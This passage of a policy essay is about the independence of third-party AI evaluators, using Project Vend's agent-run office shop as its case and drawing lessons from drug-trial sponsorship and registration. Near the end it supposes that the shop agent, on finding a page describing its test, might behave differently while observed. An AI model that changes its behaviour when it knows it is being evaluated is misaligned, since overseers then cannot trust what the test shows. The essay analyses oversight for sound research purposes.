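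Removing a veto therefore protects an evaluator's conclusions better than its evidence, which can still be redacted. This would be a problem for reports on office shops, where the evidence is more interesting than the unsurprising conclusion that the agent isn't ready. But these reports need fewer redactions, because details such as how many tungsten cubes Claudius sold at a loss wouldn't speed up a rival's research. A host would have little reason to remove anything except personal details, useful techniques and the occasional fact about an unreleased model.

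Andon Labs could easily copy METR's habit of commenting on redactions. In reviewing Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions and checked the reason given for each. It pointed out that one passage marked as intellectual property contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive.

In May 2026, METR (2026) also posted its original review of another Anthropic risk report beside an updated one, so anyone can see what changed. It advised readers to use the original. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still concludes that Anthropic's report doesn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

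### Who pays the evaluator

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to models and free tokens. Most of its money comes from donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, sets out its payment rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It asks to be paid a fair market price and rejects any payment that depends on the result. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test, and staff with a financial interest in a developer don't work on evaluations of that developer. Andon Labs could adopt these rules without changing its business. It may already follow them, but it doesn't appear to have published any such policy.

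Apollo is less specific about publication. It starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and someone has to make a case for sharing more. That makes sense for research that could help someone build a dangerous model, but a report on a snack shop should be public unless someone makes a case for secrecy. Apollo also doesn't state in its norms whether a developer may review or block a report.

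Neither way of paying makes an evaluator fully independent. Apollo Research is also building a product, Watcher, that monitors coding agents for businesses. Findings about misbehaving agents could help sell it, much as Andon Labs' experiments advertise Pion. METR has no product to sell, but it still needs developers to give it access. It lists fifteen evaluations of particular models or groups of models, twelve of them partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese models that anyone can download.

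*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) goes much further, arguing that METR is understaffed, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right that an evaluator the company can dismiss isn't a regulator. But METR published the unwelcome finding about the early-warning threshold less than two months after the article appeared, so the ties evidently don't prevent all criticism.

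A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the initial money. An evaluator could then displease a developer without losing that developer's fee. It would still depend on the industry as a whole for funding and on each developer for access, which for a shop in a developer's office also includes the room, the fridge and the customers.

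### Standards and laws

In a paper on auditing AI, Brundage (2026) writes that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. Evaluators have begun to write common rules. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A shared standard especially helps small firms. If Andon Labs alone insisted on a right to publish, a developer could hire a less demanding evaluator, but that would be harder if most evaluators insisted on the same right.

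The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI already limits how long developers can delay publication of some outside research. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They promise to bring in independent evaluators for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. They also promise to give outside researchers access to models already on the market. If those researchers find a problem and follow the rules on responsible disclosure, the developer may delay publication by at most 30 business days, about six weeks, unless publishing would materially increase a systemic risk.

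California's 2025 law on frontier AI is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to state how much outside evaluators took part in their catastrophic risk assessments, but it doesn't give the evaluators a right to publish.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to let embedded evaluators report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside frontier labs. Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

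All of these rules are about severe risks from powerful models. They don't cover an agent running an office shop, so the two companies decide the publication terms between themselves.

### What medicine learned about sponsors

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that decide whether their drugs sell. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a Cochrane systematic review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, these ratios would imply about 64 favourable results and 67 favourable conclusions per 100 sponsored studies.

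The sponsored studies were at least as careful by the usual measures, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. So the difference probably comes from things those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or not publishing bad results. Companies may also sponsor drugs that are more likely to work, which would not be bias. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often (a ratio of 0.83). There was a similar mismatch in Project Vend, where Anthropic called a shop that had lost a fifth of its money close to success.

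In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured publication bias by comparing the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 negative or doubtful trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative or doubtful. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, although the regulator considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

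Medical journals responded to problems of this kind with rules on sponsor control and trial registration. In 2001, the editors of leading journals announced that they would refuse studies in which the sponsor alone controlled the data or could withhold publication. They now advise authors to avoid contracts that limit their access to the full data or their freedom to publish when and where they choose. Since July 2005, the journals have also required researchers to publicly register a trial and the main outcome they will measure before the first patient enrols.

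Registration works because it stops companies from choosing which outcomes to report after seeing the results. Suppose nothing has changed in an office shop, and the company tracks ten unrelated measures, such as refunds, complaints and profit per sale. Each is as likely to improve as to get worse. The chance that at least three improve is about 95%, so a company that picks three after looking can nearly always report progress. If it had to name the three in advance, the chance that all of them improved would be 12.5%.

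Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government and published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 later trials, which researchers had registered. Other things also changed over those years, including the ordinary care with which new treatments were compared.

For registration to work, readers also have to compare it with the published report. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues compared 147 properly registered trials with their published articles and found that 31% had some discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes.

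### Where a shop differs from a trial

Project Vend differed from a drug trial, which tests one treatment on many patients against a fixed endpoint. It had one business at first, no control group, and a set-up that the companies kept changing. Nobody could have registered the identity episode in advance, though it was probably the most interesting event of the first phase. A strict protocol might also have stopped Andon Labs from repairing a broken tool, and everyone would have learned less.

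The plan for a shop run by an agent should be modest. Before the shop opens, the companies could publish a dated page that names the model, the agent's goal, the people who may intervene, the figures they will report and the date of the report. They could change the plan later if they logged each change. The report would still include unexpected results, labelled as such.

Cochrane's effect sizes don't transfer either. Lundh and colleagues could compare sponsored studies with hundreds of independent ones, but no such collection of independent office-shop experiments exists. Only the mechanism applies here, because it doesn't depend on the product. A sponsor that has several results and controls publication will tend to publish the better ones.

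The biggest difference from medical publishing is enforcement. Journal editors could impose their rules because drug companies needed the journals' prestige to persuade doctors. Anthropic publishes its shop reports on its own website, so no editor can reject them. Pressure would have to come from evaluators who refuse to work without certain terms, or from reporters who ask for those terms before accepting an exclusive.

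### Six terms, applied to Project Vend

Six terms would address most of the weaknesses in the reports on Project Vend. In the table, "unmet" means the companies haven't published what the term requires, though they may have it on file.

| Term | What it requires | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | The evaluator can issue its own report without the host's approval | Unknown |
| Time limit on review | The host has 30 days to ask for redactions, after which the evaluator may publish | Unknown |
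| Plan stated beforehand | A dated public page with the goal, the measures and the date of the report | Unmet |
| Intervention log | Every approval, correction or block by a person, with the date and reason | Unmet |
| Full accounts | All income and costs, including labour, tokens and unsold stock | Unmet |
| Disclosure of payments | What the host pays the evaluator, and what the agent's fees really were | Unmet |

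Andon Labs published a report on all its machines in August 2025, so it evidently had some freedom to publish, at least with names removed. But outsiders don't know whether it asked its hosts first, or what would have happened if one had objected.

A right to publish also helps readers only if someone uses it. Andon Labs appears to have issued only one of its promised periodic reports, so the plan should include a publication date. A public page posted at the start of each experiment would also help when other companies don't publish reports, because readers would know that a shop existed and that a report was due.

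A thirty-day review period is a compromise. METR sent the companies in its pilot a non-final draft only a week before the planned publication date, but they had already approved the non-public information in it. University contracts with drug companies often allow one or two months for review. A company that hosts an agent-run shop in its office mainly has to check the draft for employees' personal details and unfixed security holes, so a month should be plenty.

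Anthropic came closest to a plan in June 2025, when it named some tools that would probably help and then added them. But it didn't commit to a measure of success, so it could choose afterwards to show weekly margins. It did also report the rise in refunds and credits, which was less flattering.

Of the six terms, the intervention log would most change how readers interpret the results. In one of Andon Labs' deployments, a person stopped a sale of MacBooks for $5 each. If a MacBook costs $1,000 and a shop makes $180 in a week when someone blocks one such sale, the shop would have lost about $800 without the block. A log would let readers work out both figures. It could also help Andon Labs demonstrate progress, because a drop in how often an agent needed help, from forty times one month to five the next, would be stronger evidence than a profit.

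Reports should include both the shop's full accounts and any payment from Anthropic to Andon Labs, because Andon Labs sold labour to the agent while presumably charging Anthropic for the project. A low hourly fee in the shop's books could be a subsidy that Anthropic paid for elsewhere. The companies would need to publish only the total payment for the experiment and whether any of it depended on the results, not the whole contract.

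Only the plan has to be written before an experiment starts. The companies could still meet some of the other terms for the existing shops, for instance by counting the refused purchases in old messages. Publishing the accounts and payments would require a decision more than new research.

### Costs and objections

Some hosts would refuse such terms. METR offered the silent exit in its pilot partly to keep companies on board, and an office that invites a vending machine for fun may not want a public report about how its staff behaved. Andon Labs would lose customers and data as a result. The public would lose less, since xAI and OpenAI already have machines about which they have published nothing. Banning private shops would go too far, however, because they let developers notice and fix problems. It would be better to let a host choose a private shop and say so publicly at the start.

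Privacy is a stronger objection. It rules out publishing full logs but doesn't rule out any of the six terms, since an intervention log can omit what customers wrote. If more scrutiny is needed, an outsider could read the full messages under a confidentiality agreement and publish only conclusions and counts, which is roughly how METR works inside Anthropic. Staff should also know before they place an order that researchers may quote them.

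Publishing a trick before someone fixes it invites others to use it. Evaluators already have a reasonable rule for this. According to a summary by its British counterpart, UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding hazardous details such as working jailbreaks. Withholding those details doesn't justify hiding how many tricks succeeded.

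A public plan could also spoil the experiment. The agent in phase two had a web browser, and it might behave differently if it searched for its own name and found a page saying that researchers were testing whether it gave too many discounts. Employees who read the page might also behave differently. The companies could avoid this by depositing the plan with an outside party who confirms the date, then publishing it with the report. Until then, the public page would mention only that a shop was opening and when the results were due.

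The burden on a small team would be modest. If people step in ten times a day and spend 30 seconds on each log entry, logging takes five minutes a day, and software could record most approvals automatically. But informality did matter, because the shop might never have existed if the founders had needed a lawyer and a ten-page protocol before suggesting the idea at a meeting. For a trial of a few weeks, like the one at Fortune, one page before it starts and one page of figures at the end could be enough. A business that runs for years and employs people should have to publish more.
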